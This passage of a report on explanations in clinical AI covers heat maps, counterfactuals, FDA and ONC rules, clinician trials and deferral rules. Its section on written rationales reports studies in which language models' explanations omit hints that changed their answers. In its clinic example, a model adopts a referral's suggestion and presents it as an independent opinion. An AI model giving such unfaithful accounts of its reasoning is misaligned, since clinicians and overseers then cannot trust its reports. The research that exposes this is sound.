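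Separately, the two findings add only 6 and 10 points. The other 10 appear only when both are abnormal, and the formula splits them evenly, so the final values don't show this interaction, which a doctor might want to know about. The values also depend on the starting point. Measured against the average patient in intensive care, the same heart rate might contribute almost nothing. The contributions add up just as well when the prediction is wrong, so a bar chart of them is no evidence that the patient has sepsis. It also doesn't show that lowering the heart rate would lower the risk.

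The number of groups doubles with every added input. Epic's second sepsis model has 66 inputs, which makes more than 70 quintillion groups. Software therefore has to estimate the values or use shortcuts that work for particular types of model. Estimates can differ depending on how the software fills in the absent inputs, especially if it creates combinations that never occur in real patients.

### Heat maps

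A heat map colours the parts of a scan that most affected the output. One way to make it is to cover each patch of the image in turn and record how far the score falls. Another is to calculate how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel or region.

Heat maps can expose gross errors. If a map highlights a label in the corner of a chest X-ray, the model is probably using the wrong evidence. A map that highlights part of the lung is much less informative, because it doesn't show whether the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a tube. People reading the map tend to assume the model responded to whatever a radiologist would have looked for.

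Some saliency maps depend little on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned settings of image-recognition networks with random numbers, which destroyed their ability to recognise anything. Some mapping methods still produced almost the same picture, partly because they pick out edges in the image. Other methods passed the test, so a buyer has reason to ask which method a product uses.

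### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, for example "no flag if lactate had been 1.8 instead of 3.1". A doctor can see from it how close the case was to the threshold and which result is worth repeating. It does not show that lowering the lactate would help the patient. One output usually has many possible counterfactuals, and a program that picks the smallest change may pick one that makes no clinical sense, such as making the patient nine years younger.

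Software can also retrieve stored cases that resemble the current one and show what happened to them. Clinicians already reason in a similar way, and they can question whether the cases are comparable. The value of these cases depends on how the software measures similarity. A model may match two scans because the same machine produced them, when a radiologist would care about the shape of the lesion. Three well-chosen cases can also look more persuasive than the fifty most similar, of which perhaps only eleven involved the disease. Unless the model makes its predictions by comparing cases, the retrieved ones illustrate the output but did not help produce it.

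### Written rationales from language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for any answer, citing symptoms, test results and guidelines. It produces the justification the same way it produces the answer, by predicting likely words, and nothing guarantees that the justification matches the computation behind the answer.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint in the question changed the model's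 answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Those models are now well behind the best, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

In a clinic, the hint might be the words "probably reflux" in a referral letter. A model could adopt that suggestion and then justify it from the symptoms, and the doctor would see what looks like an independent opinion. The rationale is still useful if the doctor treats it as a set of claims to check. If it includes a potassium result of 5.9, the doctor can look for that result in the chart. A product can make this easier by linking each claim to its source. Checking may show that the argument is sound, but not whether the model used it to reach the answer.

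### Does validation matter more than explanation?

Given these weaknesses, some researchers think clinicians should ask for evidence that a tool works and worry less about why it works. The philosopher Alex John London makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors had evidence that aspirin and lithium worked, but they prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London would therefore limit each system to tasks it has performed accurately in testing, and he warns that insisting on explanations could mean accepting less accurate systems.

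In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the technical side. They argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor that a particular output is right, although they can help developers find faults and describe a model's general behaviour. They recommend thorough validation instead, including at hospitals not involved in development.

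The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares their distrust of after-the-fact explanations but draws the opposite conclusion. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would be the model itself. Rudin says that for data with meaningful inputs, such as age and blood pressure, there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read.

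Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a clinician could reasonably prefer an interpretable system even if it is less accurate. A tool helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its outputs. Suppose an opaque tool catches 85 of 100 sepsis cases and an interpretable one catches 82, with the same number of false alarms. If staff act on every alert, three fewer patients get an early warning with the interpretable tool. But if staff act on 60% of the opaque tool's correct alerts and 65% of the interpretable tool's, the opaque tool benefits 51 patients and the interpretable one about 53. A small difference in how people respond can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. The argument fails if the interpretable tool's reasons also persuade staff to act on more false alarms, and only experiments with clinicians can show whether they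 do.

London's comparison with drugs is weaker than it first looks, because a model's performance depends on local patients, record-keeping and habits of treatment, whereas aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory. Hospitals would therefore have to validate models locally and repeatedly, and most have no such process. Trials that measure patient outcomes are also rare, as Abulibdeh and colleagues found. The advice to test the model instead is good, but few buyers can currently follow it. The asthma example also shows that a model can pass its test when the test records contain the same distortion as the training records.

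Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of named measurements. In the pneumonia study, the readable model was about as accurate as the opaque ones the researchers tried. Scans and free text are harder, since a single pixel or word has no fixed meaning. Researchers have built image models that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but a radiologist still has to judge whether the resemblance is clinically relevant. Because many models fit equally well, one of them is likely to be readable, but this is not guaranteed for any given task.

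Neither accuracy tests nor explanations would have been enough to expose the problem with the programme that selected patients by predicted cost. The tests had missed it, and even a perfect explanation of the model's predictions would have listed earlier bills and diagnoses, which look sensible. Clinicians needed to know that "risk" meant next year's spending.

For predictions from structured records, a hospital can reasonably ask the developer to build a readable model as well and to show how much accuracy the opaque one adds. If it adds very little, the readable model is the better choice. For scans, it makes more sense to put the effort into local testing and a clear mark showing where the finding is.

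### What US law asks a clinician to be able to review

US law gives developers a reason to make their software reviewable. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from FDA's device requirements. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
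2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion has the most direct effect on what appears on the screen. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January, recommends how to meet it. The developer should state the software's purpose, users and patients, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was built and validated. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The guidance also recommends some account of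 how the software's logic applied to this patient. These recommendations cover all three kinds of information in the table above, with no exception for complex or proprietary software. To avoid overload, the information that matters most to the decision should come first, with further detail available.

In one of the guidance's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly states its purpose, users and patients, and the task isn't urgent. FDA would still class the program as a device, despite its large training set, because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the validation cases were separate from the training cases, or which variables most influenced the options.

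The same guidance describes a program for patients with COPD, a chronic lung disease, that does better. It uses age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options. The doctor sees the patient's average beside those of similar people, along with the number of days with missing step data, none of which requires an elaborate explanation method.

FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software could stay outside device regulation only if it offered a list of options. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, a program could suggest one particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. FDA still reads the third criterion as excluding specific outputs and is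 choosing not to enforce it in these cases, so the change is narrower than a new exemption. It also creates a practical difficulty, because a doctor who sees one option has to work out unaided whether there were others.

FDA's approach to urgent decisions has changed less than the rewording suggests. Urgency used to be a reason for failing the third criterion. FDA now discusses it under the fourth, because it reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same and that FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance's examples give some idea. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from routine measurements can benefit from the new leniency, but one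 that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't, and an alert for sepsis or stroke is a device.

Even a good explanation therefore won't take a sepsis alert out of device regulation. In effect, FDA relies on explanation when a clinician has time to check the output and leaves the checking to them, but when there is no time, it treats the software as a device and can require evidence of performance. This division is sensible in principle, but the exemption is weak because developers judge for themselves whether they meet the criteria, and a doctor with 20 patients to see may never open the material that makes a tool exempt. The guidance also isn't legally binding. The EU's AI Act sets its own transparency requirements for high-risk systems.

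### What image readers have shown their users

Software that analyses scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device, and its developers cannot gain an exemption by adding explanations. The products that reached the market reflect this. Between January 2016 and October 2023, FDA cleared 104 separate deep-learning products that help clinicians detect, diagnose or prioritise disease on medical images. Most commonly, these products gave only a result for the whole image or examination, with no explanation.

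That was largely because 59% of the products were triage tools, which flag a scan without marking where the suspected problem is. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull worked this way. Most products that offered an explanation showed a location with a box or a heat map. Five described the finding in words, such as "round", and five gave measurements. One retrieved similar cases, and none offered counterfactuals. FDA has authorised hundreds of AI devices since then, so the proportions may have changed.

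For a triage product, a clinician probably most needs to know what the tool can and can't do, not more about the scan. The FDA wrote to health care providers about software that flags blocked arteries in the brain, reminding them that it is not diagnostic and can't rule out a blockage. A doctor who is reassured by the absence of a flag has misunderstood the product, and a heat map would not correct that misunderstanding.

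### Model cards and buyers' checklists

Developers often describe a tool in a model card, a short standard document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card lists the tool's intended use, the data, the performance in different groups and the known limits. A team at Duke University adapted the idea for clinicians as a one-page "Model Facts" label, which has a section of warnings like the one on a medicine packet. The team used a sepsis model as its example.

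Checklists for buyers are written from the hospital's point of view. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (2020), from the NHS technology unit NHSX, starts with what problem the buyer wants to solve and whether AI is the right solution. The ECLAIR guidelines for radiology, published by Omoumi and colleagues in *To buy or not to buy* (2021), also cover integration with existing systems, regulation, cost and support.

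The seller writes the card and can describe the patients in its own studies, but it can't know the buyer's patients. A card can give sensitivity and specificity, but only the hospital can combine them with its own sepsis rate to estimate its nurses' workload. A checklist prompts that calculation, but the buyer needs a card or something like it to supply the figures. A ward nurse is unlikely to read either document during a shift, so someone has to turn the few facts that affect bedside decisions into training and on-screen text.

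### The US disclosure rule is about to lapse

For nearly two years, US rules have required something close to a model card inside electronic health records. The requirement came from HTI-1, a rule issued by the federal office, now called ONC, that certifies health record software. Developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, funding source, output, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had to give users access to a plain-language version on the screen or through a link.

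As of early December 2026, that rule will be in force for only a few more weeks. ONC published a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on 28 October, and most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. HTI-5 removes the source attributes. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC kept its plan to abolish the model cards but dropped many other proposed cuts, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

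Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the decision, summarises the final reasons as being that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal.

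ONC is probably right that few people read the document at the bedside, and the essay concedes this. But its main readers are the committees that decide whether to buy and keep a tool, so low bedside readership is a poor test of its usefulness. Leaving safety to FDA also offers limited reassurance, because many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside FDA's device review.

Nonalgorithmic overlooks the fourth criterion when it says that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal floor for those tools. If a developer stops describing its training data and validation, its software may no longer qualify for the exemption. This gives developers some reason to keep disclosing that information, but the pressure is much weaker than a certification requirement because nobody checks before the software goes on sale.

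Hospitals that want this information will have to require it in their contracts. The essay recommends that they require the 31 attributes at purchase and with every model update, and that they keep a local record of the outputs that staff override. To show what such records can reveal, it cites a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the approval rate to 84%. The vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials, and a line on funding in a model card can alert buyers to this kind of financial interest.

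## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Regulators, buyers and developers ask for explanations largely because they expect them to improve clinicians' decisions. Researchers can test this by having clinicians judge cases with no AI, with the AI's output alone, and with the output plus an explanation. The difference between the last two conditions measures the explanation's effect. In most of the better experiments this effect has been small, and some clinicians did worse with the explanation.

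### What would count as an improvement

Many studies examine only whether clinicians found an explanation clear or trusted the tool more because of it. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests which treatment a new patient needs. The psychologists said that plots of the model's uncertainty and lists of factors for and against a prediction helped them trust it for low-risk screening. A clinic that wants staff to accept a tool needs to know this, but interviews can't show whether the psychologists' trust was justified.

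Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far a model changes what someone does. Reliance is appropriate when a clinician follows the model where it is better than their own judgement and doesn't follow it where it is worse. To measure this, the researchers compare the clinician's unaided estimate, the model's estimate and the clinician's final estimate with the true value. The clinician has relied on the model if the final estimate is closer to the model's than the unaided one was. Relying on it was appropriate if the model's error was smaller than the clinician's unaided error.

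Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, and two clinicians estimate its age from different images:

| Unaided estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 (20 days off) | 204 (6 days off) | 200 | Appropriate reliance |
| 190 (20 days off) | 204 (6 days off) | 190 | Under-reliance |
| 205 (5 days off) | 222 (12 days off) | 215 | Over-reliance |
| 205 (5 days off) | 222 (12 days off) | 205 | Appropriate reliance |

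The measure is based on how clinicians behave, not on how accurate their estimates are. If the second clinician moved from 205 to 211 days, that would count as over-reliance, even though the new estimate is almost exactly right. A shift of one day also counts the same as complete agreement with the model. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside the measure.

For a diagnosis that is either right or wrong, researchers can measure how often clinicians correct their own mistakes when the AI is right, and how often they keep their own correct answers when the AI is wrong. A clinician who always copies the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Average accuracy hides this copying, because an AI that is right nine times in ten will raise the score of any less accurate clinician who copies it.

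### Heat maps and matching images

Nicolson and colleagues tested their measure on nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, waiting at least a day between stages. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data.

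The model's estimates cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% of estimates to 69.2%, which was not significant either. All participants completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the small gain. With only ten participants, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit of a day or two.

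Individual results varied widely. Two participants cut their error by a further 7.1 days with explanations, but four did worse, two of them by more than four days. One of those two stopped looking at the algorithm's predictions, writing that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". People who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

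The task was unusual, since sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart. The model's estimates were off by an average of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying them every time. Even with explanations, they ignored better estimates about twice as often as they followed worse ones.

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested clinicians with more relevant training for the task. Its 35 participants were neurosurgeons, most still in training, who each read up to 25 brain MRI scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second increase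 was not significant. The AI alone scored 88%, so the surgeons did not clearly outperform it even with its help.

The heat maps had little effect on the surgeons' decisions. After seeing the AI's predictions, the surgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. After seeing the heat maps, they changed 13, nine for the better and four for the worse. An explanation should be especially valuable when the doctor and the AI have made the same mistake, because nothing else on the screen will prompt the doctor to reconsider. This had happened in 47 decisions by the time the heat maps appeared, and the surgeons corrected three of them.

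Jin and colleagues compared 16 heat map methods and picked the one that best reflected how the model worked, so a poor choice of map is unlikely to explain the result. They concluded that the maps marked regions but did not describe clinical features that would help a surgeon recognise a wrong prediction. The study design may also understate the maps' benefit, because each surgeon had already answered twice before seeing the map and may have been reluctant to change their answer again.

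Skin cancer specialists have tested explanations modelled on their own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with plain AI support. Adding the explanations brought no significant further gain in accuracy but did increase trust and confidence, which could be harmful when the AI is wrong.

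### A trial of deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and much larger experiment on wrong advice, tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist.

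Clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

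A clinician could have spotted the problem from the picture, but only by realising that the highlighted bones on the chest X-ray were evidence of a flaw in the model, and that its prediction for this patient therefore deserved little weight. Most clinicians have not been trained to make that inference.

The result also bears on the US exemption for reviewable software, though only indirectly, because software that reads images doesn't qualify for it. The trial shows that clinicians can see the basis for a recommendation and still misjudge it.

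### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Radiologists did benefit from written reasoning in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
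- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the ranked list scored 2.5 points higher than those without AI, but the difference was not significant.

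Part of the gain may have come from better answers. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. One extra correct case could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who copies the AI by up to five percentage points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. But that comparison leaves out cases in which the AI's help could have made the most difference, so it is inconclusive.

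Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists to find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with almost none. With the ranked list, they adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The list seems to have made its top entry more persuasive, even though doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. The comparison is rough, because the three kinds of output were not wrong on exactly the same cases.

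### Answers with citations

A language model can also cite published sources, which gives the doctor something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering dermatology questions (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after reading the system's answer and rating whether each cited source supported it.

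Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 64% of their own mistakes when the system was right and kept 65% of their own correct answers when it was wrong. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported the system's answer:

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected own mistake when the system was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
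| Kept own correct answer when the system was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Judging the sources was a sensible strategy, because the system was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the rest. When physicians saw support, they corrected 93 mistakes and abandoned 15 correct answers to follow wrong advice. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the harm in each case. Fifteen missed melanomas, for instance, could outweigh many corrected errors about mild rashes.

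Chanda and colleagues can't show that the citations caused these changes, because nobody saw the answers without citations. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may also have been more likely to rate its source as supportive. The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in linking claims to sources. A guideline can contain the exact sentence the system cites and still apply to a different stage of the disease or a different kind of patient. Physicians therefore need to check that the source exists, says what the system claims, and fits the case. The language models in both experiments are well behind the current best, so newer systems probably make fewer such errors, but physicians may then get less practice at catching the ones that remain.

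The layout of an explanation seems to matter more for speed and comfort than for accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners each diagnose 40 lung cases using a conversational AI whose explanations took the form of a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors averaged 88 seconds with tables and 106 with flowcharts. They found decision trees the least demanding and trusted highlighted text most. Accuracy was between 95.5% and 97.3% for all four layouts.

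Because scores were that high and the doctors had only three answers to choose from, no layout could have helped much. Explanations were available for every case, so the experiment can't show whether having one is better than not. The doctors' trust again didn't match their performance. They rated tables lowest for trust, although they worked fastest with them and were about as accurate as with the other layouts.

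### How good is the evidence?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations from image-reading AI. Thirty-three involved ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, partly because they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians high-risk. In 21 studies, researchers collected opinions or had a few specialists inspect the explanations, without measuring whether anyone's decisions changed. Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work.

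Of the 34 studies in the review that directly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit, but this total overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes gains that came from predictions. For example, the review lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, although it reports elsewhere that the heat maps added no significant improvement.

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and their results were much less favourable. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

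Some impressive results come from studies whose designs were very likely to show a benefit. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that heat maps raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. The radiologists had already read the same scans without the maps, so the second look could explain the gain. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the advice was always correct, so anything that made clinicians more willing to agree with it would have raised their scores.

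A fair test of explanations would compare clinicians with and without them while keeping the AI's predictions the same, as Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) recommend in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*. They also recommend measuring how often people catch errors, how long they take and how heavy the workload is. A hospital could run a small version of this test before buying a tool, using past cases with known outcomes and including some wrong predictions.

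Din and colleagues consider similar cases, counterfactuals and explanations expressed as clinical concepts more promising than heat maps. The study they consider most rigorous favoured counterfactuals, but its 118 participants had no medical expertise. In another study, 16 clinicians improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. These results justify larger trials but are weak evidence for choosing one product over another.

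### Why the results differ

An explanation helps a clinician separate good advice from bad only if it looks different when the advice is wrong and the clinician can recognise the difference. A heat map over the lower right lung can look the same whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The maps from Michigan's biased models did look different, but clinicians failed to act on the difference. Written reasoning and citations contain specific claims that a clinician can compare with the scan or the source, which may be why they influenced decisions more. The comparison helps only if the clinician makes it carefully, as the 15 abandoned answers in the dermatology experiment suggest.

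Two sets of small studies on prostate MRI fit this account. Radiologists who saw heat maps and similar displays complained that the displays marked the wrong places, and the radiologists' accuracy did not improve. Seven radiologists who worked with explanations based on clinical concepts reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in other ways too, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the different results.

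Expertise can either reduce or increase the benefit of an explanation. Beginners may gain more from seeing where to look, since specialists already know, but they are also less able to tell when a highlighted region is irrelevant. Nicolson and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which explanations helped people who were not experts in the task but did not significantly help experts. In the fetal-age experiment, years of experience did not predict who gained from explanations.

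How much an explanation helps also depends on how difficult the task is. If clinicians are already right 95% of the time, or have corrected most of their mistakes after seeing the prediction, there are few errors left for an explanation to fix. On very difficult tasks, clinicians may not know enough to judge the explanation. One sonographer couldn't see why the system had matched an image with fetuses of completely different ages, and so made little use of the explanations.

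Checking takes time. When the conversational AI in Chu and colleagues' experiment was less reliable, doctors using the decision tree took an average of 107 seconds per case, up from 79. Emergency physicians may not have those extra 28 seconds. Din and colleagues describe a real-time deployment during the COVID-19 pandemic in which 45 emergency physicians received AI readings of chest X-rays, with heat maps, but did not change their diagnoses. Time pressure may be one reason, but none of the experiments described here deliberately varied it. Doctors may also not use explanations as a safety check. In an eye-tracking study that Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

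### Uses other than accuracy

Explanations may also help with auditing, learning and conversations with patients, which experiments on diagnostic accuracy don't measure. When Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons why they would look at an explanation, the most common answers were to build and calibrate trust (18 surgeons), to verify the AI's decisions (16) and to resolve doubts about a prediction (15). Seven wanted to learn from the AI and five wanted to check it for unfairness. So the surgeons mostly wanted explanations to check individual outputs, the use with the weakest experimental support.

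The case for using explanations to audit models is stronger. A doctor who sees one heat map that highlights the bones may dismiss it as a glitch. A reviewer who looks at 200 maps from the same model has a much better chance of noticing that it keeps responding to age, and has time to investigate. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* treats interpretability more broadly, as the ability to anticipate how a model will behave and recognise how it is likely to fail. However, Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations were ineffective at exposing misleading patterns that a model had learned. A hospital could test its auditors by giving them a model with a known fault and seeing whether they find it.

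Trainees might learn from an explanation that points out a feature they had overlooked. To find out, researchers would have to test them weeks later without the tool. Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time, so it is equally possible that constant prompts make people worse at reading scans alone.

Patients need a different kind of explanation. A heat map of her mammogram is unlikely to help a woman decide whether to have a biopsy, but she may want to know how often the tool is wrong for women like her and what happens if she waits. Stan and colleagues recommend involving patients in the evaluation when explanations are meant to inform shared decisions. Researchers would then measure whether patients understand their options, even if the explanation didn't change the doctor's diagnosis. The explanation would still have to be accurate, because a doctor who repeats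 a plausible but false rationale could lead the patient to agree to treatment for the wrong reason.

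## When should a case pass from the algorithm to a clinician?

Explanations don't reliably help clinicians notice when a tool is wrong, so it makes sense to decide in advance which cases the algorithm may handle and which need a person. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) supports this with an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks and where the AI alone did better than the person alone. Sending each case to whichever is more likely to get it right could avoid some of that loss.

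Deferral means that a rule sends the case to a clinician to decide, whereas abstention only means that the model withholds its prediction. If a stroke tool abstains on a blurred scan without alerting anyone, it has not deferred the case, and the scan may sit in the queue as if it were normal.

### From fixed exclusions to learned rules

The simplest rule is a list of patients the algorithm never handles, such as the pregnant women and under-22s whom IDx-DR's authorisation excludes. Anyone can check whether staff followed such a list, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting cases it can't handle. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that language models would make a recommendation for a patient whose context was missing from their training with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case. A rule based on confidence would let that recommendation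 through, and a fixed exclusion would stop it only if someone had anticipated that kind of patient.

An algorithm with a confidence threshold answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise defers to a clinician. *READY or Not* (2026) traces the best-known version of this rule to Chow, who published it in 1970. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual measures, which are coverage (the share of cases the algorithm answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). If an algorithm answers 700 of 1,000 test cases and gets 14 wrong, its coverage is 70% and its risk is 2%. With so few errors, the true risk could plausibly be above 3%, so a careful team sets the threshold using the upper end of the plausible range.

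Those two measures leave out what happens to the other 300 cases. *READY or Not*, which is about AI agents in businesses generally, treats human review as part of the system to be tested. Suppose clinicians get 30 of the 300 wrong because these are the harder cases. Together with the tool's 14 errors, that makes 44. If the same clinicians would have made only 40 errors on all 1,000 cases, the tool has made care slightly worse, even with a 2% risk.

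Teams can also build clinical priorities into the confidence score. *CRS-Triage* (2026) describes a model that sorts patients by urgency and bases its confidence partly on the gap between the two most likely categories. Training penalises the model for being confident when it might underestimate a patient's urgency. A second penalty applies if average confidence falls below a target, because the model could otherwise avoid every mistake by deferring every patient to a clinician.

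With a band of scores, the algorithm clears patients below a lower limit, flags those above an upper limit and defers those in between to a clinician. A learned rule estimates, for each case, whether the algorithm or the clinician is more likely to be wrong. Unlike fixed exclusions and confidence thresholds, both methods require an estimate of how well clinicians perform.

### Working out the band from costs

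A team can calculate the limits of the band if it puts numbers on the harm of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, M the harm of a miss, F the harm of a false alarm and R the burden of a clinician's review. The clinician misses a share m of patients with the disease and raises false alarms in a share f of those without it.

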